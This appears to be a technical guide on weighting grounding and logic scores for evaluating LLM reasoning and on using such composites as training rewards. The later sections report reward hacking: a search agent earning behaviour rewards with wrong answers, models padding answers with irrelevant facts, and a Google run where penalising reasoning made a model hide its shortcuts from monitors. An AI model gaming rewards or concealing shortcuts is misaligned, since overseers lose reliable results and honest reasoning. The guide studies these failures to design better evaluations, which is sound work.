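One way to fit w is to try several values and keep the one whose composite agrees best with human judgement. *Sell More, Play Less* (2026), a benchmark of sales conversations, did this for two scores, the customer's intention to buy and selling skill. The average correlation across four models was 0.802 at a weight of 0.1, 0.804 at 0.3, 0.862 at 0.5 and 0.727 at 0.7. The researchers chose 0.5, which is sensible among these four values, but the best weight could lie anywhere between 0.3 and 0.7, and for one of the models the first three values did almost equally well. A finer grid, scored on answers not used for fitting, would give stronger evidence.

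The fit should also include w = 0 and w = 1, because a composite can be worse than one of its parts. In *A Multi-Dimensional Quality Scoring Framework for Decentralized LLM Inference* (2026), the composite with default weights correlated at 0.513 with the reference measure of quality, while the best single evaluator reached 0.754. If G alone predicts human judgements better than any mixture, the consistency check may be too noisy to include, or the human raters may have ignored logic in their overall judgements. Comparing L with separate human labels for logic can distinguish these cases, since L will disagree with the labels if the check is too noisy and match them if the raters ignored logic.

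The meaning of a weight depends on the target it was fitted to. *TRACE* (Kim and Yang, 2026) combines two scores for the structure of an argument, giving 0.7 to whether each sentence plays a recognised role, such as claim or evidence, and 0.3 to the flow between sentences, because an argument needs well-formed parts before their sequence can matter. The combined score had a correlation of 0.74 with accuracy across 39 benchmarks. But a false sentence can be a well-formed claim, so the metric doesn't check whether a source supports the sentences or whether the argument is valid, and its weight of 0.7 is not evidence for any particular value of w.

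### Nominal and effective weights

The nominal weight w in the formula sets the trade-off between G and L, but how much each affects the ranking also depends on how much it varies. *Ratings and rankings* (Paruolo, Saisana and Saltelli, 2011) illustrates this with a dean who gives equal weight to publications, teaching and administration. If publication scores have seven times the variance of each of the other two and the three are uncorrelated, publications account for 78% of the variance in the final index and each of the others for about 11%.

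G and L can behave the same way. Suppose that, across the models in a comparison, the standard deviation is 0.02 for G and 0.20 for L. With w = 0.5, a typical difference in G moves the composite by 0.01 and a typical difference in L moves it by 0.10, so L drives the ranking about ten to one. Paruolo and colleagues describe an older measure called the effective weight:

effective weight of G = covariance of wG with the composite ÷ variance of the composite

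If G and L are uncorrelated, this gives 0.01² ÷ (0.01² + 0.10²), or about 1% for G and 99% for L.

To give both scores equal influence, the evaluator needs 0.02w = 0.20(1 − w), so w ≈ 0.91. This also magnifies noise in G. Suppose sampling and checker errors shift each model's G by about 0.01. At w = 0.5, the composite moves by 0.005, about a twentieth of its standard deviation. At w = 0.91, it moves by 0.009, more than a third of its standard deviation at that weight. Grounding checkers often disagree about which claims are at fault, so part of the 0.02 spread in G may be noise. Giving the scores equal influence would then make the ranking depend partly on that noise.

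Equalising is also unnecessary when w is based on harms. If the models really differ little in grounding, L should decide the ranking, because the differences in harm between them come mainly from L. The effective weights are still worth publishing, since a reader who sees "50% grounding" will assume that grounding strongly affected the ranking.

Correlation between the scores causes a further distortion. *Purely analytic composites* (Beauducel and Kock, 2026) gives a matrix formula that adjusts for it, so that the scores' squared correlations with the composite are in the intended proportions. But if G and L have a correlation of 0.5 and the evaluator wants G's squared correlation with the composite to be four times L's, the formula gives L a weight of zero, because G alone already produces that ratio. For any larger ratio, L's weight is negative, so satisfying more rules would lower an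 answer's score.

### Preset weights

*Measuring Reasoning Quality in LLMs* gives each model six scores. Four depend on final answers: correctness, agreement between samples, robustness to rewording, and efficiency. The other two are the stability of the written reasoning and local coherence, the absence of contradictions between neighbouring sentences. None compares claims with a source, so correctness is the closest to G. The table shows three of the six weights in each preset.

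| Preset | Correctness | Local coherence | Efficiency | Ranking of seven models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.17 | baseline |
| Safety | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.05 | unchanged |
| Accuracy | 0.50 | 0.15 | 0.05 | unchanged |
| Efficiency | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.30 | unchanged |
| Medical triage | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.03 | unchanged |
| Legal/compliance | 0.15 | 0.35 | 0.03 | unchanged |
| Edge device | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.50 | two pairs swap |

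The researchers explain two of these choices. The safety preset weights coherence more heavily than agreement between samples because a safety review looks for contradictions in the argument, whereas repeated answers partly reflect random sampling. The accuracy preset gives agreement a weight of only 0.10 because its correlation with correctness was 0.93, so a larger weight would count nearly the same information twice. Both reasons are good, but they justify only the order of importance, not the specific numbers. The researchers call the presets illustrative and tell users to adjust them.

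The edge-device preset, for small computers with limited power, barely changes the ranking. Gemini-2.5-Flash passes DeepSeek-V3, 0.662 to 0.657, and Phi-2 passes Qwen2.5-1.5B, 0.460 to 0.459. The presets had produced much larger changes before the researchers corrected errors in how their program extracted answers and measured agreement. Those errors had made the choice of weights look more important than it was.

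The stable ranking doesn't show that the presets work as labelled. The legal preset gives local coherence its largest weight, 0.35, but the effective weight of coherence, calculated from the seven models' published scores, is about −0.10. Coherence varies little between these models and tends to be higher in those that do worse on everything else. Phi-2 has the highest coherence but still ranks last. A law firm that chose this preset to find the most coherent model would get almost the same ranking if coherence were left out.

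*Filtered Reasoning Score* uses equal weights instead. An LLM judge rates faithfulness (here meaning internal consistency), coherence, utility and factuality from 1 to 5, and the score is their average. The first three have correlations of 0.90 to 0.98 with each other, so most of the weight falls on what is effectively one logical quality. Ranking the models by faithfulness alone gives a correlation of 0.994 with the full ranking, compared with 0.861 for factuality alone.

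This grouping can change a score considerably. One trace from Phi-4-Reasoning reached the right answer and then kept repeating itself. It got 5 for factuality and 2 for each of the three logical marks, which gives 0.44 on a scale from 0 to 1. If the evaluator first averaged the logical marks and then weighted that average and factuality equally, the trace would score 0.63.

The researchers also recalculated the results without each component in turn. The full score separated models of similar accuracy 7.4 times as widely as accuracy did, and the score without factuality separated them 9.5 times as widely. Someone who chose weights to spread models apart would therefore drop factuality, the only component that measures grounding. The researchers kept it because it provides independent information and detects coherent reasoning built on invented facts.

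Regrouping the measures doesn't always change the ranking much. *FinTrace* (2026), a benchmark of financial agents, averages nine measures. Six come from LLM judges, so the judges have 67% of the weight. When the researchers instead gave the judges' measures half the weight and the three algorithmic ones the other half, the ranking barely changed.

### Sweeping w

Sweeping the weight shows which conclusions depend on it. For example, the sweep could use the scores from *Measuring Reasoning Quality in LLMs*, with correctness in place of G and local coherence in place of L.

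| w | First | Second |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.01 | Phi-2 | LLaMA-3.1-70B |
| 0.01 to 0.06 | Phi-2 | Claude Haiku 4.5 |
| 0.06 to 0.09 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Phi-2 |
| 0.09 to 0.49 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | LLaMA-3.1-70B |
| 0.49 to 1 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | DeepSeek-V3 |

Claude ranks first unless nearly all the weight goes to coherence. Second place is more sensitive to the weights. DeepSeek leads LLaMA by only 0.739 to 0.737 at w = 0.5 and trails it at w = 0.48, so anyone reporting DeepSeek as second should mention how narrow its lead is at equal weights.

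Rankings can change at the break-even weights, where two models' combined scores are equal. For a weighted average, simple algebra gives these weights exactly, but a coarse grid can miss them. *LivingArena* (2026), in which models question each other, combined scores for asking and answering at weights of 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. GPT-5.5 came first at every weight, but DeepSeek-V4-Flash was second at 0 and fifth at the other four. The grid does not show where between 0 and 0.25 it fell.

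Some rankings depend much more on the weights. In *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026), which tests whether models can stand in for survey respondents, one alternative weighting produced a model ranking that correlated at only 0.50 with the default ranking. Two statistical baselines still beat every model under all the weightings tried, so the paper could safely report that finding, but not the order of the models. *Epistemic Stance Flexibility Probing* (2026) makes the same distinction in its own results. The same four models led under every composite rule, but the researchers call the order of the top three an artefact of the weights.

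### Three planted-error tests

A sweep cannot reveal whether G and L detect the errors they should. For that, the evaluator takes good answers, changes each in a known way and compares the scores before and after. Here is one of the hospital answers with three changes:

- **Original.** Every surgical ward has its own pharmacy. Ward A is a surgical ward. So ward A has its own pharmacy.
- **False premise, valid steps.** Every surgical ward has a helipad. Ward A is a surgical ward. So ward A has a helipad.
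- **True premises, reversed conclusion.** Every surgical ward has its own pharmacy. Ward A is a surgical ward. So ward A does not have its own pharmacy.
- **Correct answer, awkward wording.** No surgical ward is without a pharmacy of its own, and ward A, being surgical, is no exception.

Suppose L has one rule, that the conclusion must follow from the other claims. The scores should be:

| Version | G | L | Composite | At w = 0.5 |
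|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3/3 | 1/1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| False premise | 1/3 | 1/1 | 1 − 2w/3 | 0.67 |
| Reversed conclusion | 2/3 | 0/1 | 2w/3 | 0.33 |
| Awkward wording | 3/3 | 1/1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| Awkward wording, if a failed translation counts as a broken rule | 3/3 | 0/1 | w | 0.50 |

With the false premise, only G should fall. If G stays high, the grounding checker may be accepting whatever sounds plausible. If L falls, the consistency check is using outside facts, and the composite will penalize the same error twice. The editor must change the pharmacy to a helipad in both places, because changing only the premise would also break the inference. *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (2026) checked by hand that each altered trace contained exactly one intended error.

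With the reversed conclusion, L should fall to 0. G also falls, but only by 0.05 in an answer with twenty claims, so most of the penalty has to come from L. LLM judges are unreliable here because they tend to repair arguments as they read. *LogicGraph* (2026) describes a proof that left out the rule connecting its premises to its conclusion. The LLM judges accepted the step even though a formal verifier rejected it. The evaluator should therefore also test subtler faults, such as inferring that ward A is surgical because it has a pharmacy. In that example, only L can fall because every claim has support.

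The awkward version says the same thing as the original, so its score should not change. If the translator cannot formalise it, the failure should lower coverage, not L. Counting the failure against the answer gives a composite of w, which is below the false-premise answer's score whenever w is less than 0.6. The test also needs a flawed answer in equally awkward wording, because a check can pass the good one by accident. *Measuring Reasoning Quality in LLMs* gives any single-sentence response a coherence of 1, even "Ward A has a pharmacy and has no pharmacy".

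Two studies from mathematics and engineering show why such tests are worth the effort. In *Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?*, Taşaltı, Hüdaverdi and Semedo (2026) tested a published metric that uses reasoning quality as a gate, counting a correct answer only if an LLM judge also approves the reasoning. They made four altered copies of each of 720 correct solutions. One copy had a wrong number in the middle of the reasoning but kept the right answer.

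| Judge | Accepted the originals | Accepted copies with a wrong number |
|---|---|---|
| V4-Flash | 93% | 93% |
| Qwen3.6 | 98% | 98% |
| R1-distill, the metric's own judge | 90% | 92% |

V4-Flash and Qwen3.6 rejected many solutions whose final answer was wrong, but rejected them less often when the researchers had changed the reasoning to match the wrong answer. The metric's own judge accepted most wrong answers. With current models, which usually get the answer right, the reasoning check changed the score by only 4.1 points on average, down from 19.7 with an older generation. If L never changes in response to bad reasoning, the composite equals G plus a constant.

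*EngTrace* (2025) planted one defect in each of 120 good engineering solutions, half of them wrong digits and half conceptual errors, such as a misstated formula. A judge got credit only if it flagged the altered step and did not flag the same step unaltered, so a judge that flagged every step would score zero. None of the four judges tested caught more than about a third of the conceptual errors. With only 60 conceptual errors, the 95% confidence interval for a catch rate of one third is about 23% to 46%, so comparing two similar checkers requires several hundred examples.

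Planted errors are usually more clear-cut than the errors models make on their own. A check that misses planted errors is unfit for use, but catching them doesn't guarantee that the check will catch natural ones, so the evaluator should also score the answers that people labelled in step 2.

### Publishing the components

For the sound report on ward A, a full entry could read "G = 0.80 (8 of 10 claims), L = 0.80 (4 of 5 rules), composite = 0.80 at w = 0.67, first of three for any w between 0.33 and 0.80." The evaluator should add the coverage of the consistency check and the catch rate on each planted-error test. A reader who disagrees about the harms can recalculate the composite with another weight.

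Coverage, meaning how many sessions produce measurable behaviour, can matter more than the weights. *CogArena* (2026), which tests AI agents in behavioural experiments, found the same ranking under four weightings when it averaged over all sessions. But one Qwen3 model scored 26.4 over all sessions and 48.3 over the 41 in which its behaviour was measurable. *CogArena* therefore reports coverage next to every composite score.

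## Training or selecting models with the composite score

A developer can use a composite score both to grade a model's answers and to change what it writes. In reinforcement learning, the model writes several answers to a question, a program gives each one a numerical reward, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. A simpler method is to sample many answers and keep the one with the best score. A weighting that ranks existing answers well can fail under either method, because both favour any answer that scores high, including kinds that were rare when the evaluator tested the weighting. In **reward hacking**, a model's reward rises but the quality the reward is supposed to measure does not.

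### The cheapest component

A model could raise the score of the sound report on ward A by correcting its two unsupported details and its faulty step, or by deleting all three. Either change raises G and L to 1, so the composite rises from 0.80 to 1.00 at any weight. Deleting requires no knowledge of the hospital, so the model is likely to learn to delete errors before it learns to correct them.

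The weight also affects which component training improves. Suppose that raising G by 0.1 takes three times as much training as raising L by 0.1. Under a weighted average, improving L raises the score faster when w is below 0.75, the point where w/3 equals 1 − w. The weight of 0.67 derived earlier from equal harms may suit ranking, but training with it would mostly improve L.

Selecting answers by the composite score can favor false ones even if no model is trained on the score. Suppose each sampled answer has a 1% chance of being coherent but false and scoring above every true answer. If a developer keeps the highest-scoring of 10 samples, the chance of keeping such an answer is about 10%. With 100 samples, it is about 63%. Drawing more samples can therefore raise the score of the selected answer while making it more likely to be false.

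### Precision, detail and relevance

Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model, to write long answers with fewer false claims. For an answer with T claims, of which F have support, their reward is:

reward = F ÷ (T + 1) + λ × log(1 + F) + μ × (1 if a judge prefers the answer, otherwise 0)

The first term is almost the same as G. The second rewards detail, and the third uses an LLM judge to compare the answer's relevance and general quality with those of a reference model's answer. A badly formatted output gets −1. Because the reward has no consistency score, the experiment shows how a model exploits a grounding reward but doesn't test how it trades grounding against logic.

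Two simpler methods tried earlier raised precision but had different drawbacks. The first sampled ten answers per question and trained the model to imitate the one with the highest precision (G). Average precision on six benchmarks rose from 45.0% to 55.9%, but the number of supported claims per answer fell from 23.5 to 17.5. The second trained the model on pairs of answers that differed in precision but had similar lengths. This raised precision to 67.8% and supported claims per answer to 25.7, but GPT-4o preferred the new answers to the original model's only 37.8% of the time.

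An early experiment with reinforcement learning produced another failure. When asked who Leon Wildes is, the model said that he is an immigration attorney and that details of his work were not readily available, then gave many correct facts about immigration law. The answer was precise and detailed but mostly irrelevant, like the reply about garden designers that VeriScore had credited.

The researchers then trained the model with different versions of the reward. The win rate is how often GPT-4o preferred the trained model's answers to the original model's.

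| Terms in the reward | λ | μ | Precision | Supported claims | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | – | – | 45.0% | 23.5 | 50.0% |
| Precision | 0 | 0 | 69.7% | 30.0 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail | 0.01 | 0 | 74.5% | 38.3 | 36.9% |
| Precision and relevance | 0 | 0.1 | 68.1% | 29.0 | 54.4% |
| All three | 0.01 | 0.1 | 67.1% | 32.8 | 51.8% |
| All three, more weight on detail | 0.1 | 0.1 | 67.0% | 44.2 | 45.7% |

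Rewarding precision alone did not shorten the answers this time. One reason may be the extra 1 in the denominator, which prevents division by zero but also favours longer answers. One correct claim scores 1/2, and fifty score 50/51. Judging by its 43.5% win rate, the model seemed to be adding facts with less bearing on the question. Adding a reward for detail made this worse. A developer who chose among these models by G would pick the one with 74.5% precision, whose answers GPT-4o chose least often.

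The relevance term raised the win rate to 54.4% and lowered precision by only 1.6 points. But raising λ to 0.1 brought the problem back, and the formula shows why. The last model in the table wrote about 15 more supported claims per answer than the model with no detail term, which added roughly 0.041 to its score at this weight. Its lower precision subtracted about 0.011 and its lower win rate about 0.009, so its score rose overall even though its answers were less relevant. This estimate uses averages from the final tests, and the judge during training was a different model, but it shows how a term that looks small can outweigh a safeguard.

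Chen and colleagues used different models for training and testing, so the gains are less likely to come from the quirks of one judge. Both stages still relied on VeriScore's method and an LLM's preferences, with no human checks. The 54.4% win rate is an average across six benchmarks, and on one of them the rate was 47.1%.

### SAIL-RL's product and inner average

Shu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *SAIL-RL*, trained a model that answers questions about images, using a reward much closer to a composite of G and L. An LLM judge, Gemini, gives the reasoning a 0 or 1 on each of three tests:

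- **Logic.** The model sets the problem up properly, and its steps contain no contradictions, miscalculations or fallacies.
- **Grounding.** The steps do not conflict with the image, the question or, where neither settles the matter, general knowledge.
- **Answer consistency.** The final answer follows from the reasoning.

The average of the three is the thinking score. The model must also decide whether a question needs written reasoning at all, and it gets a 1 if its decision matches a label in the training data. The full reward is:

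reward = 0.9 × (decision × thinking score × correct answer) + 0.1 × format

Shu and colleagues compare the product to a logical AND and say it imposes a zero-tolerance penalty. That is true of the decision and the answer, because a zero on either removes 90% of the reward. It isn't true of the three tests inside the average:

| Response, with the right decision and format | Reward |
|---|---|
| Correct answer, passes all three tests | 1.00 |
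| Correct answer, fails one test | 0.70 |
| Correct answer, fails two tests | 0.40 |
| Correct answer, fails all three | 0.10 |
| Wrong answer, passes all three | 0.10 |

A correct answer whose reasoning contradicts the picture can still score 0.70, because logic and answer consistency make up for the missing grounding. Multiplying the three test results would prevent this.

The table compares several rewards on MathVision (mathematics with diagrams), LogicVista (visual logic) and MMMU (questions from many academic subjects). The "average" reward replaces the outer product with the mean of the decision, the thinking score and the correctness of the answer. The last three rows keep the product but give one test half the weight in the thinking score and the other two a quarter each.

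| Reward | MathVision | LogicVista | MMMU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer only | 47.3 | 61.4 | – |
| Average | 46.1 | 60.7 | 63.8 |
| Product, equal weights | 49.4 | 63.8 | 66.1 |
| Product, more weight on logic | 50.0 | 63.3 | 65.8 |
| Product, more weight on grounding | 49.2 | 64.2 | 65.9 |
| Product, more weight on answer consistency | 49.3 | 63.5 | 66.5 |

The product beat the average by 2.3 to 3.3 points. On the two benchmarks with results for both the average and rewarding correct answers alone, the average did slightly worse, so adding a reasoning score in the wrong form may be worse than leaving it out. Shu and colleagues blame reward hacking, in which a good answer makes up for poor reasoning. The reverse, in which good reasoning makes up for a wrong answer, may matter too. If the decision is right, the average gives a wrong answer with perfect reasoning 2/3, the same as a correct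 answer with worthless reasoning.

Changing the weights had much less effect. All four weightings averaged between 59.7 and 59.9 across the three benchmarks. The researchers see a trade-off in which each weighting helps one benchmark and hurts the others, but the differences are at most half a point. They also report the equal-weight score on MathVision as 49.4 in one place and 49.6 in another, so differences this small are not very reliable.

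The judge's scale mattered more. Replacing its 0-or-1 verdicts with scores anywhere between 0 and 1 lowered accuracy by 2.1 to 4.4 points. Shu and colleagues suggest that a judge can't reliably tell reasoning that deserves 0.7 from reasoning that deserves 0.8, and that the resulting noise disrupts training. This is a reason not to ask a judge for a fractional L, though it applies less to fractions that come from counting claims or rules.

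The logic score comes from a judge, not a solver, so its reliability depends on how well the judge spots bad steps. In the planted-error tests by Taşaltı and colleagues, judges accepted most solutions that contained a wrong number. SAIL-RL's accuracy fell by only about one point when a weaker judge, Qwen2.5-VL-32B, replaced Gemini. This small drop means the method can use a cheaper judge, but it doesn't show that either judge catches bad logic.

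### A linear reward that paid for looking careful

In Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, the composite includes a grounding term that the model could earn without being right. The model was a search agent with 4 billion parameters, which answers questions by querying a collection of documents. Its reward added five terms:

- F1, here the overlap between the words of its answer and those of the correct answer
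- a grounding reward for overlap between its answer and the passages it retrieved
- a penalty for the number of searches
- a penalty for repeated searches
- a penalty for malformed search commands

The last four terms counted toward the score even when the answer was wrong. An agent could do well on all four by making one valid search and copying words from the results.

After 500 training steps, the agent answered about 26.8% of held-out questions exactly right. By step 1,000, it was making about one search per question. Its training score had risen to about 0.50 and its grounding to about 88%, but its held-out accuracy had fallen to 19.9%. Training collapsed at step 1,302, with outputs so long that they hit the length limit. Verma doubled the limit, but training collapsed again at step 1,416.

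Verma argues that changing the weights would only have moved the problem, because some mixture of the other terms would still have been easier to earn than correctness. The repair was to multiply those terms by a factor that depends on F1:

reward = F1 + F1 × σ(F1) × (grounding reward − penalties)

Here σ is the logistic function, which makes the multiplier 0 when F1 is 0, 0.31 when F1 is 0.5 and 0.73 when F1 is 1. Suppose good behaviour can add at most 0.4 to the score. Under the old sum, a completely wrong answer with perfect behaviour scores 0.4, while a partly right answer with an F1 of 0.3 and no credit for behaviour scores only 0.3. Under the new formula, the wrong answer scores 0 and the partly right one still scores 0.3. Because the multiplier rises smoothly with F1, an almost correct answer still gets some credit for grounding, whereas a strict pass-or-fail gate would give it none.

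According to Verma, the hacking stopped. Tests of other versions support the design, but only in broad terms. A run without the gate did not collapse but performed worse, which suggests that the linear sum was not the only cause of the earlier collapse. A run with F1 as its only reward collapsed by about step 600 after the agent made too many searches, so the extra terms were useful once the agent could no longer earn them with wrong answers.

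The size of the improvement is unknown. Two evaluations of the best version, each with 500 questions per dataset, gave average accuracies of 30.8% and 23.1%, and Verma does not resolve the discrepancy. This gap is larger than the fall in accuracy that revealed the hacking. The size of that fall may also be unreliable, because early evaluations in the project used only about 36 questions per dataset.

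The gate has two other weaknesses. If nearly every answer is wrong, as on a very hard task, the multiplier stays near 0 and the model learns nothing about good behaviour. Verma recommends first training on worked examples, giving partial credit or starting with easier questions. The formula also multiplies the penalties by the gate, so a completely wrong answer receives no extra penalty for using ten searches. Gating only the grounding reward would preserve the penalties.

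### Rewarding steps that a solver can check

*Rewarding Novel Deductions* (Ali, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents SPRING, a method that gets its process score from the solver Z3 instead of an LLM judge. The model translates a logic puzzle's clues into formulas and writes each reasoning step both in words and as a formula. Z3 then labels each step.

SPRING rewards only **novel** steps, because a model rewarded for every valid step could raise its share of valid steps by rewording known facts. A step is novel if it follows from the clues without repeating one, and does not already follow from the accepted steps or from the puzzle's basic rules.

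Suppose wards A, B and C are on floors 1, 2 and 3, one per floor. The clues are that ward C is on floor 1 and that ward A is above ward B. The solver would treat these steps as follows, taking them in order:

| Step | Result |
|---|---|
| No two wards share a floor. | Not novel, because it is a basic rule |
| Ward C is on floor 1. | Not novel, because it repeats a clue |
| Ward B is on floor 2. | Novel |
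| Ward B is not on floor 3. | Not novel, because the previous step implies it |
| Ward B is on floor 3. | Contradictory |

The reward has two parts. If the translated clues contradict each other, the model gets only the base part.

base = 0.60 × correct answer + 0.15 × parsed + 0.10 × format

process = 0.40 × novelty + 0.30 × consistency with the answer − 0.15 × contradictions

reward = base + (0.5 + 0.5 × correct answer) × process

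A wrong answer keeps half of its process score, so good partial reasoning is still rewarded, unlike in SAIL-RL. The amounts also limit how far reasoning can compensate for a wrong answer, whereas Verma's linear sum had no such limit. If every term runs from 0 to 1, a wrong answer can get at most 0.60, while a correct, properly formatted answer gets at least 0.70 even with the worst process score.

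Ali and colleagues tested four models on three sets of puzzles. SPRING beat the best training on final answers alone in all twelve comparisons, by 5 to 16 percentage points. These results for Qwen3-4B-Thinking on ZebraLogic, a set of grid puzzles, show what the separate terms did:

| Reward | Puzzles solved | Steps in failed attempts | Contradictions per 100 steps in failed attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
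| SPRING | 73.7% | 9.4 | 0.46 |
| Without novelty | 61.4% | 49.1 | 6.77 |
| Without novelty or the contradiction penalty | 66.1% | 11.2 | 2.52 |

The best training on final answers alone solved 67.3%, more than training that penalized contradictions and rewarded consistency but not novelty. The same was true for three of the four models on these puzzles, although results on the other two sets were mixed. The version with the contradiction penalty but no novelty reward also produced more contradictions than the version with neither. Ali and colleagues suggest that a penalty discourages bad steps without guiding the model towards useful ones.

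An undeserved high score is harder to get from a solver than from an LLM judge, but SPRING still depends on the model's own translation of the clues. SPRING catches some mistranslations by checking that the translated clues lead to exactly one answer, and the accuracy term lowers the reward if that answer is wrong. The method suits puzzles because their clues contain all the relevant facts. It doesn't check claims against outside evidence, so it covers L but not G.

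SPRING, SAIL-RL and Verma's repair all use known correct answers to constrain the other terms. A developer training a model to write open-ended reports often has no such answers. If the model then games both G and L, their composite can't reveal it, which is why Chen and colleagues needed a separate judge of relevance.

### The objection to scoring written reasoning

A reward that raises accuracy can still make a model's reasoning less useful for finding problems. If the score penalizes admitting mistakes or shortcuts, the model can escape the penalty either by avoiding them or by not mentioning them.

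Google found evidence of the second response after a penalty for shortcuts accidentally affected a model's written reasoning. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). They come from a small training run that was not part of any production model. During the run:

- words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning
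- features of the solutions associated with shortcuts became 26% more common
- the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%

If the 26% rise reflects the number of shortcuts, unmentioned ones became about four times as common. Anyone who monitored only the reasoning would have thought the model was improving. In a comparable run where the scorer had no access to the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, which supports the view that the penalty caused the omissions. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) gives the accident as an example of why Google does not penalize what a model writes in its reasoning.

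In *RL's a Hell of a Drug*, an episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, Bronson Schoen of the AI safety organisation Apollo argues that messy, jargon-filled reasoning can be a better sign than polished reasoning, because it suggests that training has put less pressure on the text. L would tend to score the polished reasoning higher, since garbled steps are hard to formalise.

Other rewards for reasoning may not have the effect that Google found. Google's penalty targeted signs of misbehaviour, whereas SPRING mainly rewards useful deductions, and SPRING's higher accuracy suggests that the reasoning itself improved. A drop in written contradictions is weaker evidence of improvement, because a model can also contradict itself less by writing less, and SPRING's failed attempts were much shorter than those of the version without novelty.

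Leaving the reasoning unscored also has a drawback. When Shu and colleagues rewarded only correct answers, the judge found increasing mismatches between the model's reasoning and its final answers late in training. Reasoning that doesn't match the answer is of little use for monitoring.

One compromise is to score only the text that users receive. Chen and colleagues had the model separate its reasoning from its answer, and checked claims only in the answer. If users need an argument, the developer can require one in the answer and compute G and L there. Leaving the earlier reasoning unscored removes the direct pressure on it, although training on the answer could still change it indirectly.

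The developer should also keep some measures out of the reward, such as human ratings, accuracy on new questions or the rate of unmentioned shortcuts. If the composite rises while one of these gets worse, training should stop until someone has read the high-scoring answers. The developer should repeat the planted-error tests on the trained model's answers, since a checker that worked on the old answers may miss faults in the new ones.
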